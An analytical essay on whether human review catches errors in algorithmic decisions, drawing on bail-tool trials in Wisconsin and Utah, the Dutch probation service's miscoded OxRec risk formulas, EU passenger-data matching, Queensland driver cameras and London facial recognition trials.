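Defenders of human judgement also point out that judges and juries act with public authority. Lasagni and Contissa agree that this gives them a political endorsement that would be hard to extend to an algorithm, though they think the public can have some control over how a system is designed. This is a good argument about who should decide, but the defendant cannot learn from it why he is in jail. It is also weaker when the judge merely signs an order based on a company's score.

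A judge who wrongly believes that tenants are less reliable than homeowners might affect 500 defendants a year, and a colleague may believe the opposite. The same mistake in a state-wide tool might affect 50,000, and getting a different judge doesn't help a defendant if the new judge uses the same score. Each defendant sees only his own result, so an individual appeal is unlikely to uncover the pattern. An auditor with all the results is more likely to find the mistake, and the authority can then correct the formula and recalculate every old score, which isn't possible when the mistake is a belief that a judge never wrote down.

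## What do experiments show about people who check an algorithm?

Explanations do not reliably help reviewers decide whether to believe an algorithm's output. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites studies in which explanations did not improve people's use of an algorithm's predictions. Some explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, or when the explanation had no basis in how the algorithm worked. He also cites evidence that people get worse at noticing and correcting a model's errors when they can see how it works.

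Experiments can test Lasagni and Contissa's expectation that reviewers will do little more than trust or distrust the software. Researchers show an algorithm's output to some people, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' decisions.

### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by doing nothing because the system raised no alarm, like a border guard who ignores a forged passport because the scanner showed a green light. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong output despite evidence against it, like an officer who arrests the man at the top of a facial recognition list even though that man is far taller than the thief in the footage.

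Experts make these errors too. According to Green, training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people have explicit instructions to verify what the system tells them. (In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on something similar when it required COMPAS scores to come with a list of concerns about the tool.)

People also reject correct outputs. Green cites studies in which they discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. This makes the problem hard to fix with a general instruction. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may prevent some wrongful arrests, but it will also lead them to reject correct matches.

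Two early laboratory experiments in criminal justice, both from 2019, asked people to predict reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results. In one experiment, Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi found that participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases when they saw the algorithm's advice. The figure alone doesn't show whether they should have changed their minds more often, because that depends on how often they disagreed with the algorithm and who was right.

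The other experiment, by Green and Yiling Chen, did compare accuracy. Participants who received the algorithm's advice predicted better than those who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm itself. The advice reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, although its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

A tool can also influence people who never defer to it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they had a risk assessment. A judge deciding whether to jail a mother of two for theft might think the risk score is too high and still give less thought to the children than she would have without the score. Counting how often she overrides the tool would not reveal this influence.

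### Why a high override rate proves little

Green notes that several official guidance documents treat a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the software too often. Disagreement then looks like evidence of proper review. An invented example shows why it may not be. Two reviewers each check 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 200 are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
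| Overrides | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 60 | 90 |
| Right outputs reversed | 240 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 380 | 120 |

Reviewer A overrides the software three times as often as Reviewer B and leaves nearly twice as many wrong decisions as there would be without review. She rejects 30% of the wrong outputs and 30% of the right ones, so her overrides are no better than choosing files at random.

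Overriding a yes-or-no output turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than she spoils. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases, she breaks even when

(chance she overrides a wrong output) / (chance she overrides a right output) = (1 − e)/e

If 20% of a tool's outputs are wrong, a reviewer has to be four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one just to correct as many errors as she introduces. If only 5% are wrong, she has to be 19 times as likely. A reviewer who improves the results of a poor tool could therefore worsen those of a good one.

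This counts every error equally. If nearly all of A's overrides released people, and the authority thought detaining someone needlessly was far worse than releasing someone who reoffends, it might be satisfied with her record. It would need to know which way she overrode the software and how often she was right.

For risk scores, selective labels make it impossible to fill in the middle rows of the table case by case, but randomised trials can still compare groups of decisions.

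### The Dane County trial

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first randomised field trial of how algorithmic risk assessments affect judges' decisions. At a first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random selection of cases assigned over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, the judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation based on them. The judge decided the other cases without them.

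*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,891 first arrests, using a slightly updated version of the data from *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation about 75% of the time when the judge saw it and 70% of the time when the judge did not. Most of the matching decisions made with the PSA would therefore probably have been the same without it, so the 75% rate does not show how often the judge followed the tool.

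When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. Without seeing the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail and set cash bail for 89 people for whom it recommended a signature bond.

To find out whether the PSA improved these decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as a false positive if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this, but random assignment makes the two groups alike, so each should contain about the same proportion of people who would have behaved well. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the judge gives signature bonds to 600 well-behaved people with the tool and 580 without it. The tool has then reduced false positives by 20, whether each group contains 700 such people (from 120 to 100) or 800 (from 220 to 200).

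In the real data, the PSA made no statistically significant difference to false positives, false negatives or total errors, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new offence or a new violent offence. Seeing a recommendation also did not make the judge noticeably better at departing from it in the right cases.

On its own, the PSA would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for non-white defendants, so the results do not show that the judge should simply have followed it. For violent offences, the judge did better than the PSA if a needless bail order counted as at least 0.35 times as bad as wrongly granting a signature bond. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA alone was clearly better.

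They also looked for a rule about when to show the judge the PSA. The best rule they found was to show it only when the scores for missing court and for new offences were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Even this rule reduced errors by only one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

The trial is good evidence about only a few judges, possibly just one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the 2020 analysis covers a single judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues also use interim figures, based on about 40% of the enrolled cases, and present them as an illustration of their method. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised the final report separately in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

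### The same tool in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties. The judges made their first bail decision without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could speak. They read the charges, a short sworn statement (usually from the arresting officer) and whatever they found in an online search of criminal records. In about half the cases they also had the PSA.

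These judges were much harsher than the tool. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, they set cash bail in about 80% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and about 72% if they had. Across all cases, seeing the PSA raised the rate of agreement from 42% to 48%, an increase close to the one in Dane County.

An override therefore tended to spare someone cash bail in Dane County and to impose it in Utah. Judges who saw the PSA departed from it in about 25% of cases in Dane County and 52% in Utah, but these rates do not show which way the judges departed or whether they were right.

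Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends partly on what one thinks bail is for. Imai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of defendant:

- those who would not be arrested again with or without cash bail
- those who would be arrested again either way
- those whose new arrest cash bail would prevent
- those who would be arrested again only if the judge set cash bail, perhaps because they lost their job while in jail

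Some defendants would be arrested again whether or not the judge set cash bail, and others only if released without it. A conventional risk score estimates what happens if the judge releases someone without bail, so it gives both groups the same high risk, although bail prevents a new arrest only in the second. Imai and colleagues assigned weights to new offences, to bail itself and to the regret of having set bail needlessly, then varied these weights. The more harm they attributed to cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better than those made without it, as one would expect from a tool that made judges more lenient. When they attributed less harm to bail, the case for the PSA was weaker or unclear.

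### Green's argument and the best reply

Of the 41 policies Green reviewed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that they all depend on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, which people have not shown they can do. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect the algorithms to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Green thinks catching mistakes is harder than making the prediction.

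He also thinks the promise of oversight does harm, because it makes a poor tool look safe enough to use and lets the agency and the company that sold the tool blame the official who signed off when something goes wrong. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

*Loomis* is one of Green's main examples. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green objects that a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a tool that isn't allowed to change any has no purpose.

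He objects to later human intervention partly for practical reasons. People have to know they have a right to it and use that right after the decision has already harmed them, and a review may be slow. He also expects the review to be poor, because the reviewer is no better at recognising a bad output than the official who first received it.

The best reply is that a person may know things that are not included in the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a gang tattoo and an expression of remorse. A judge can also consider the shoplifter's new job and his move to his aunt's home, which are not factors in the PSA. On this view, the reviewer only has to recognise when something outside the algorithm's calculation matters, and does not have to do the calculation better than the algorithm.

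There is some evidence that good judges draw on facts in the case files. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied what distinguished the one judge in ten whose overrides improved on a bail tool. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the three researchers added facts from the case files, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, to a model of the judges' decisions. This made the model better at predicting what the better judges would do, but worse at predicting the others. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did little to predict how someone would behave. The study covered only 62 judges, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

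The Utah figures are also weak evidence that judges may notice differences in risk among people the PSA would release. In cases where the PSA recommended release but the judge had not seen the PSA, 9.8% of the people the judge released were arrested for a new offence within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Imai and colleagues warn against reading much into such raw figures because of selective labels.

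People who have more information do not necessarily use it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2001 experiment in which a simple rule based on two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. In a 1975 study, judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

Green is right that lawmakers never tested their assumption that people can check an algorithm effectively, but he goes too far if he means that nobody can. In Dane County the human judge did better than the PSA, so his premise that the algorithm predicts better than the person checking it does not always hold. However, a right to human intervention gives people whichever reviewer is on duty. If only one judge in ten can improve on the tool, most people who use the right will get a judge who cannot.

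In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are less worried about automation bias than Green is. They conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges and find no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. But this offers limited reassurance to someone who needs a wrong score corrected, because a judge who pays little attention to a tool isn't checking it either. The best studies also cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States, and small average effects could hide some cases in which a judge deferred to a wrong score.

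### Reviewing a finished decision

All the trials and laboratory studies above concern people who receive advice and then make a decision. None of them has a second person review a decision that someone else has already made, which is what "remedy" usually means in law. The results may not apply to that kind of review, and it is not obvious in which direction they would be wrong.

The closest evidence comes from two experiments on legal judgements. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* compared participants who gave their verdict before seeing an AI system's assessment with participants who saw the assessment first. When the assessment was wrong, participants who judged first were closer to what the testimonies indicated. When it was right, seeing it first appeared to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second, which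 had more participants and a more sensitive scale.

Someone reviewing a decision after the fact normally starts by seeing the algorithm's output and a colleague's decision. Experiments with hypothetical cases have found that professional judges are prone to anchoring, where an earlier figure pulls their own estimate towards it, and to confirmation bias, where they favour evidence for what they already believe. A file that opens with a score of 5 and an order for detention seems likely to trigger both. The authority could hide the score and the order until the reviewer has formed her own view, but then she would be deciding the case again, which takes longer than checking it.

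Later review also has advantages that these experiments did not test. The reviewer may have more time and new evidence from the affected person. She also sees a different mix of cases, because people who know that a decision is wrong have more reason to complain. Suppose 20% of all speeding fines are wrong, but half of the contested ones are, because motorists usually know whether they were on that road. If she reviewed every fine, she would reduce the number of errors only if she were more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong fine as a right one. She can reduce errors among the contested fines by being even slightly more likely to overturn the wrong ones.

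This advantage largely disappears with predictions. A man jailed because of a high risk score wants to get out whether or not he would reoffend, and he may not know whether he would. If 20% of the predictions are wrong, close to 20% of the complaints may be about wrong predictions too, and the reviewer would still have to be about four times as likely to overturn a wrong prediction as a correct one.

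## What have human reviewers done in real risk-assessment systems?

The trials in Wisconsin and Utah compared groups of decisions but could not show which individual scores were wrong. The Dutch probation service's use of OxRec is a rare case where this can be checked. From 2018 until autumn 2025, its software calculated scores with the wrong formulas, and anyone with the right ones can work out the correct scores. A probation officer looked at every score and gave her own judgement before the advice went to a prosecutor or judge. Officers used the tool more than 87,000 times in 2023 and 2024 alone, yet nobody noticed the fault until government inspectors read the code.

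### The faults in OxRec

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* presents the results of an investigation that ran from January to October 2025, the Dutch justice inspectorate's first into algorithms. The inspectors compared the program code with the published formulas and found three mistakes, all present since 2018:

1. OxRec has one formula for detained people and another for everyone else, and the software applied each to the wrong group. People who were not in detention looked riskier than they should have, and detained people looked less risky.
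2. The software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained.
3. In the formula for reoffending of any kind, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571, so people who misused drugs got scores that were too low.

The mistake about short detentions did no harm while the formulas were swapped. A man who had been in prison for four months should have been assessed with the formula for detained people. The software put him in the other group, but because of the swap, that group was assessed with the formula he needed. If programmers had corrected only the swap, the software would have started using the wrong formula for him.

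The Dutch version also lacks two of the original inputs, migration background and severe mental illness. The probation service dropped migration background to avoid treating people differently because of their ethnicity. The software instead gives everyone 30.75% of the weight that a migrant would have received, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had a migration background. There were no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the software scores everyone as having no such illness, which gives a man with psychosis a lower score than OxRec's developers intended.

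The inspectorate explains that properly removing an input requires recalculating all the weights, because each depends on the others. The service could have done this with the data it had collected since 2018, but never did.

Even without these faults, it was doubtful that the tool suited Dutch cases. Its weights come from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, but Dutch officers also use it for suspects who have not been convicted. When the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people, its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. It also greatly overestimated how many would reoffend, so the developers lowered everyone's result by the same factor.

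Eleven of the 13 remaining inputs are defined differently in the two countries. For example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month in the Swedish data, while the Dutch definition also includes voluntary work and looking after one's children. An officer who follows the Dutch instructions correctly may therefore enter an answer that doesn't match the definition used to build the formula.

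### What the 21% measures

After the inspectorate published its findings in February 2026, a member of parliament asked about errors in "about a quarter" of cases. The state secretary replied with figures of 21% for reoffending of any kind and 6% for violent reoffending, as Struijs and Van Bruggen record. These are the shares in which OxRec would have given a different risk category if the service had used it as its developers intended:

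| OxRec's category | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The percentages, including the 21%, come from simulated cases, not from people OxRec assessed. The inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one in both the faulty and the intended way. All combinations count equally, including those no client has ever had. For example, half of the simulated people are women, regardless of the share of women among probation clients.

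Officers use OxRec about 43,500 times a year. If 21% of those uses gave a wrong category, that would be roughly 9,100 wrong categories a year, though the real number could be much higher or lower.

The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. In the simulation, 75% of the estimates for any new offence were too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. The rest were too high, by an average of 6.2 points, and some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. But three of OxRec's four answers for length of detention are for people detained for at least six months, whose scores the swap reduced. If most real clients have spent little or no time in detention, scores that were too high may have been more common in practice than in the simulation.

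The errors for violent reoffending were smaller, about one point on average, because there the two formulas differ less.

"Correct" in the table means only that the category matches the one the developers intended. The inspectors did not check who went on to reoffend. The 21% also includes the effect of leaving out migration background and severe mental illness, so repairing the swap would not bring it down to zero. The state secretary nevertheless attributed all of it to faults in the implementation.

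### How probation officers used the score

Before an officer sees a score, she talks to her client and to people around him, and fills in a structured questionnaire about nine areas of his life, such as housing, money, friends and attitude. Then she answers OxRec's questions. The software shows her the result, immediately prompts her to enter her final judgement of the risk, and copies the percentage and the label into her report. She may depart from OxRec's result, but must give reasons if she does.

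The inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring in this order of events. The training was also inconsistent. Officers learned that the tool supplements their judgement rather than replacing it, but they also heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

When OxRec rates someone low-risk and the officer thinks the risk is medium, the podcast also suggests that she check whether the percentage is within one or two points of medium and adjust her judgement accordingly. This would be reasonable if the percentages were right, but the simulated errors for general reoffending averaged about five points, so the fault alone could easily have put someone in the wrong risk category.

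The inspectors interviewed five officers. Some gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment and said they had to think and justify less because of it. In doubtful cases, it could be decisive. Others said they still had to write out their full reasons and could depart from the score. Five interviews are too few to show how common either attitude is.

In a 2021 statistical study cited by the inspectorate, Van den Berg and colleagues found that the OxRec score and the criminal record influenced officers' final judgement more than anything else. They did not consider the score decisive, but it was the most important factor in judgements about violent reoffending.

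In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases.

### What an agreement rate cannot show

An agreement rate of 78% is compatible with both excellent and useless review.

Suppose that officers assess 1,000 people, OxRec puts 210 of them in the wrong category, and the officers disagree with it 220 times. (The 210 comes from the simulated error rate, so this is only an illustration.) At best, the officers correct all 210 errors and reject only 10 correct categories, which leaves 10 people in the wrong category, judged against the intended formula. At worst, they accept all 210 errors and reject 220 correct categories, which leaves 430 people in the wrong category. In both cases, they agree with OxRec 78% of the time. If they disagreed at random, they would reject only about 46 of the 210 errors.

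An officer who departs from a correctly calculated risk category may be right, since she might have information that the tool doesn't use. But most of the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's bail study did worse than the tool when they overrode it.

Officers may also agree with OxRec without deferring to it. Both assessments draw on the client's record, work and drug use, so they will often reach the same conclusion independently. The Dane County trial could measure this kind of agreement because the judge decided some cases without seeing the PSA. There is no such baseline for OxRec, and the inspectorate could not establish whether officers would have judged differently without the tool.

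If the Dutch service has kept the answers that officers entered, it could run them through the correct formula and check whether officers disagreed with the category more often when it was wrong. A clear difference would be good evidence that they noticed something. The inspectorate did not make this comparison or investigate which real cases had been given the wrong category.

### The tools for sex offences

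Probation officers use three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sex offences. STATIC-99R covers facts that do not change during supervision, such as previous convictions. STABLE-2007 covers things that may change slowly, such as impulsiveness, and ACUTE-2007 covers immediate warning signs, such as access to potential victims. Each tool's score is a sum of whole-number points. The service used STATIC-99R about 1,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

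Officers are much better prepared to use STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 than OxRec. They take a course of about six months, the manuals run to more than 560 pages, and the software shows how many points each answer contributed, whereas OxRec shows none of its weights. Yet officers' agreement with these tools is higher, at 82.1%. Perhaps people who understand a tool find more reason to trust it, or perhaps both the tool and the officer react strongly to the same facts. The inspectorate found no faults in the tools' code, so the extra agreement may be entirely justified. But it could also be misplaced, because nobody has validated STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on a Dutch population, as far as the service's documents show, and the Dutch study of STATIC-99R did not test its calibration.

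Officers can also make mistakes of their own when using these tools. The software does not combine the results of different tools, so an officer who uses more than one has to do it herself. Under the service's manual, she starts from the STATIC-99R category and moves it up one level if STABLE-2007 is high, or down one if it is low. For example, a man with 4 points on STATIC-99R is in the medium-high category. If he also has 12 points on STABLE-2007, which counts as high, his combined category should be high. If the officer forgets this step or averages the results, the combined category will be wrong even though the scores were calculated correctly. The inspectorate warned of this risk but did not measure how often it happens.

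The labels may also mislead judges. "High" on STATIC-99R begins at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, well below OxRec's cut-offs of 30% and 50%, and the software gives no percentage for STATIC-99R. A judge could easily think that a man reported as high-risk on STATIC-99R is as likely to reoffend as one reported as high-risk on OxRec.

### Why nobody noticed

An officer had little chance of finding the swapped formulas. She saw a percentage but not how the software had reached it, and an estimate of 34% that should have been 39% does not look odd. She also deals with one client at a time and often doesn't hear whether he reoffended, so she could not have noticed that people in detention were doing worse than their scores predicted.

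A programmer with the published formulas could have run the same file twice, once with the person listed as detained and once as not detained, and checked the results against a hand calculation. The inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to catch the fault. Nobody had overall responsibility for the algorithms, and knowledge about them was spread across the three probation organisations.

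An officer should have found it easier to correct for the missing question about severe mental illness. She may know that her client has psychosis, which is the kind of information defenders of human review have in mind. But OxRec contains a more general question about psychological problems, and an officer who answers yes could reasonably assume that the software has taken the psychosis into account. The inspectorate concluded that officers did not learn enough about OxRec to judge when it was less reliable. There are no figures on how often they still raised the risk rating for such clients.

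One outside warning came in 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The service answered that OxRec does not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changes the result by only 0–2% on average.

Under the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an authority may use an input that is probably a proxy for ethnicity only under strict conditions, one of which is that the input substantially improves the tool. If the neighbourhood score has as little effect as the service says, it can hardly meet that condition. The inspectorate found that the service had taken no steps to prevent or measure discrimination in the five years since Van Dijck's article. Probation officers could not have solved this in their own cases,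 because they do not decide which inputs OxRec uses or how much each one counts.

Judges were the next people who might have noticed the fault. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, and there are probably more, because only some Dutch judgments appear online. The estimate mentioned was always the one for reoffending of any kind, which had the larger errors. A few judgments gave the percentage as well as the category. Judges were in a worse position than the officers to find the fault, because they had the officers' reports and had not entered the answers themselves.

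One inspection of the code revealed a system-level error that tens of thousands of individual reviews a year had missed. Some officers may still have protected their clients from the error without knowing it existed. An officer who thought a score of "high" did not suit a man and wrote "medium" may have cancelled out the effect of the swap in his case. But her disagreement would have looked like any other difference of opinion, and nothing in the system connected it with her colleagues' disagreements. A pattern might have appeared if somebody had separately counted how often officers thought the scores of detained people were too low.

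### Was the tool only a mirror?

The government responded on 12 February 2026, the day the probation service suspended its use of OxRec. In its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid passed on the service's view that the algorithms are not decisive and do not replace professional judgement, but act as a "mirror" in which officers check their own assessment. Van Bruggen (2026) repeated this defence to parliament three weeks later in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend’*.

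Using OxRec as a check on officers' judgement has some merit. Officers did their own research first, they disagreed with the tool in 22% of cases, and their advice covered much more than the risk of reoffending. But the service made the check compulsory and told officers that their own judgement was no better than chance. It also wants OxRec back because the tool makes advice more efficient and consistent. The tool can make advice more consistent only by changing what some officers write, and when its score is wrong, some of those changes will be for the worse.

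When asked, Van Bruggen also said she knew of no concrete cases in which people had provably received an unjustly harsher punishment because of an algorithm's estimate. She referred to the February letter for an explanation. There, the ministry says nobody can establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, let alone whether courts would have decided differently, because advice always rests on a human judgement that no one can reconstruct.

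These statements offer very little comfort, because although no case is known, the government also believes that none could be proved. Struijs's question about how many violent offenders had been released earlier because of the errors went unanswered for the same reason. Human judgement was supposed to protect people from a wrong score, but it has made it harder to find out whom the score harmed. If software alone had set the conditions of release, a programmer could have rerun the old cases and listed everyone whose conditions would have been different.

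The service could use the stored answers to recalculate the scores, at least for the swapped formulas and the drug weight, and find the people whose category would change. This would not depend on an officer's memory, though the ministry is right that she cannot say in 2026 what she would have written in 2021 if she had seen a different score. The service could start with people who are still under supervision and whose risk was scored too high, and have an officer assess them again. It could also start with the 97 published judgments. Neither the February letter nor the March 2026 answers include any such plan.

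The service was also slow to stop using OxRec. The inspectorate warned its boards in July 2025, and the service corrected the swap that autumn, but officers went on using the tool until February. At the usual rate, that is about 3,600 times a month. According to the state secretary, cited in Struijs and Van Bruggen, the service needed time to make new working arrangements, without which the quality of its advice would have fallen. This may well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tool was only a mirror, since officers who had already reached their own conclusions should not have needed months of preparation to work without it.

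During the pause, officers still estimate the risk of reoffending, with a colleague checking their work in place of OxRec. The service can use this period to test its own defence. If officers put about the same share of clients in each risk category as they did before February, OxRec probably had little influence on the overall pattern. The comparison would be imperfect, because the checks by colleagues may also change what officers write. Once OxRec returns, a better test would be to have officers record their own category before they see the software's.

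The service plans to bring the tool back after verifying all of the software and looking into possible discrimination. The government expected to update parliament on its progress in autumn 2026, but appears not to have done so by early October.

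## Does review work better when the output can be checked against a fact?

A Dutch probation officer had no fact to check an OxRec percentage against, but an officer reviewing a match between an airline passenger and a wanted person can often compare their dates of birth. If reviewers fail mainly because nothing can show that a risk score is wrong, they should do much better when reviewing matches and recorded events, which concern facts that already exist.

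Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving the same reviewers some outputs that can be checked against a fact and some that can't. The available figures on how people reviewed air passenger matches, photographs of drivers and facial recognition alerts differ a good deal.

### Air passengers

Airlines that fly into or out of the EU must send their booking data to a Passenger Information Unit in the member state concerned. The unit's software checks each passenger against databases of wanted people and against set criteria, such as a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers use, or luggage that does not fit the length of the trip. Staff then review every match and decide whether to pass it to the police or another authority.

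In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of all passengers, and reviewers passed 0.11% of all passengers on to the authorities, according to the European Commission (2020). Reviewers therefore dropped 81% of the matches. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%, so they dropped 84%.

The CJEU based its statement in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) that at least five in six matches proved incorrect on these numbers. Five in six is 83%, which is slightly too high for 2019. "Incorrect" is also a little strong, because reviewers dropped some matches without showing that they were wrong. They could not confirm some passengers' identities, and some alerts concerned offences too minor for the passenger data rules. The European Commission adds that member states did not all count in the same way.

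A high rejection rate proves little by itself, but these reviewers often had a reason that someone else could verify. Suppose the software matches a passenger named Maria Silva with a Maria Silva wanted for drug trafficking, but the wanted woman was born in 1971, the passenger was born in 1994, and their passport numbers differ. The reviewer drops the match, and any colleague with the same file would do the same. A reviewer given a 34% chance of reoffending has no comparable fact to check it against.

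The reviewer can do this only if the airline has sent a date of birth, and on flights within the EU it often has not. One member state reported that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because confirming them was too cumbersome or impossible. Failure to confirm a match favours the passenger, because the unit may pass it on only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion. So the high rejection rate partly reflects this rule, not only the reviewers' skill at spotting errors.

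Matches with set criteria are harder to check than watch-list matches. A reviewer can confirm that a man booked through a suspicious agency and took an unusually expensive route, but cannot confirm that he is smuggling heroin until someone searches his suitcase. The published percentages combine the two kinds of match, so they do not show whether review works equally well for both.

The CJEU requires individual review of both kinds of match. Staff need objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the result is discriminatory. The software's criteria must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt.

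The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, at least well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not show her the criteria at that stage. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security prevents it.

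The CJEU excluded self-learning systems both because they are opaque and because the legislation requires "pre-determined" criteria, which software does not have if it keeps changing its criteria. The second reason would not apply to a model that learned from past data but no longer changes, though such a model could be just as opaque.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, thinks this asks too much of the reviewers. Its *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* argues that so many false matches should be ample evidence that the software is unsuitable. EDRi has a point about the burden, since in 2019 staff looked into more than four people for each one they passed on. The CJEU accepted the false matches because the system had also identified real suspects, but held that its suitability "essentially depends" on the review working properly. That seems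 defensible as long as the review comes before any action against the traveller, since having an official read your booking is much less serious than being led away at the gate. This order also means that the figures concern preventing wrongful suspicion and do not show how well the same staff would put right an arrest that had already happened.

### Phones, seat belts and speed

Queensland, in Australia, uses cameras and image recognition software to detect drivers who hold a phone or do not wear a seat belt. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives figures for each stage of the process in 2024:

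| Stage | Number | Share that went further |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the camera company's staff | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Reviews by the state revenue office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines | 114,000 | |

The company's staff rejected about 95% of what the software sent them. This does not mean that the software was wrong 95% of the time in any ordinary sense, because it sends more photographs than it strictly needs to while the developers improve its accuracy. Two people at the revenue office then looked at each remaining case, and about 23,000 cases ended without a fine. (The percentages are approximate, since the software can assess the same photograph more than once.)

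The reviewers had to decide from a photograph whether the driver was holding a phone or wearing a seat belt. A driver who contests the fine in court can ask the judge to look at the same photograph. A risk score is much harder to check this way, although a photograph does not settle every case. A black wallet can look like a phone, and a dark belt can be invisible against a dark coat.

It is hard to say how many such mistakes got past all three people. The total of 114,000 includes fines the authorities later withdrew, which the audit does not list separately. The transport department checks weekly whether the software's results agree with human assessments, but these checks would miss a wallet that both the software and the staff mistook for a phone. The Queensland Audit Office criticised the department for never doing a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras, though it counted human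 review among the measures that support accuracy and fairness.

Speeding can be easier to check because the reviewer may not have to rely on the instrument that made the accusation. Some cameras measure a car's speed by radar and also take two photographs of it, a fixed time apart, as it crosses lines painted on the road. The second calculation is just

speed = distance / time

If a motorist is fined for driving at 68 km/h where the limit was 50, he or an official can check the radar reading against the photographs, even months later. If the photographs were taken half a second apart and the car moved 9.4 metres between them, it was travelling at 18.8 metres per second, or about 68 km/h. If it moved only 6.9 metres, it was travelling at about 50 km/h, and the radar reading was wrong.

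### Faces in a London crowd

Facial recognition also produces checkable outputs. If checkability were enough, police officers should be good at catching false matches.

London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras filmed people as they passed, software compared their faces with a watch list, and officers decided whether to stop anyone it flagged. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six trials, which researchers watched alongside the officers.

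Of the 42 matches analysed, officers rejected 16 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

Newspapers and broadcasters reported this as an error rate of 81%. Davies (2019), for ABC News, wrote that the report found 81% of the flagged suspects to be innocent, and Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, gave the same figure. The figure includes every match that the police did not confirm. Nobody identified the 16 rejected people or the four who disappeared, so the software was wrong in between 14 and 34 cases (33% to 81%). The Metropolitan Police, which had commissioned the report, attacked its findings.

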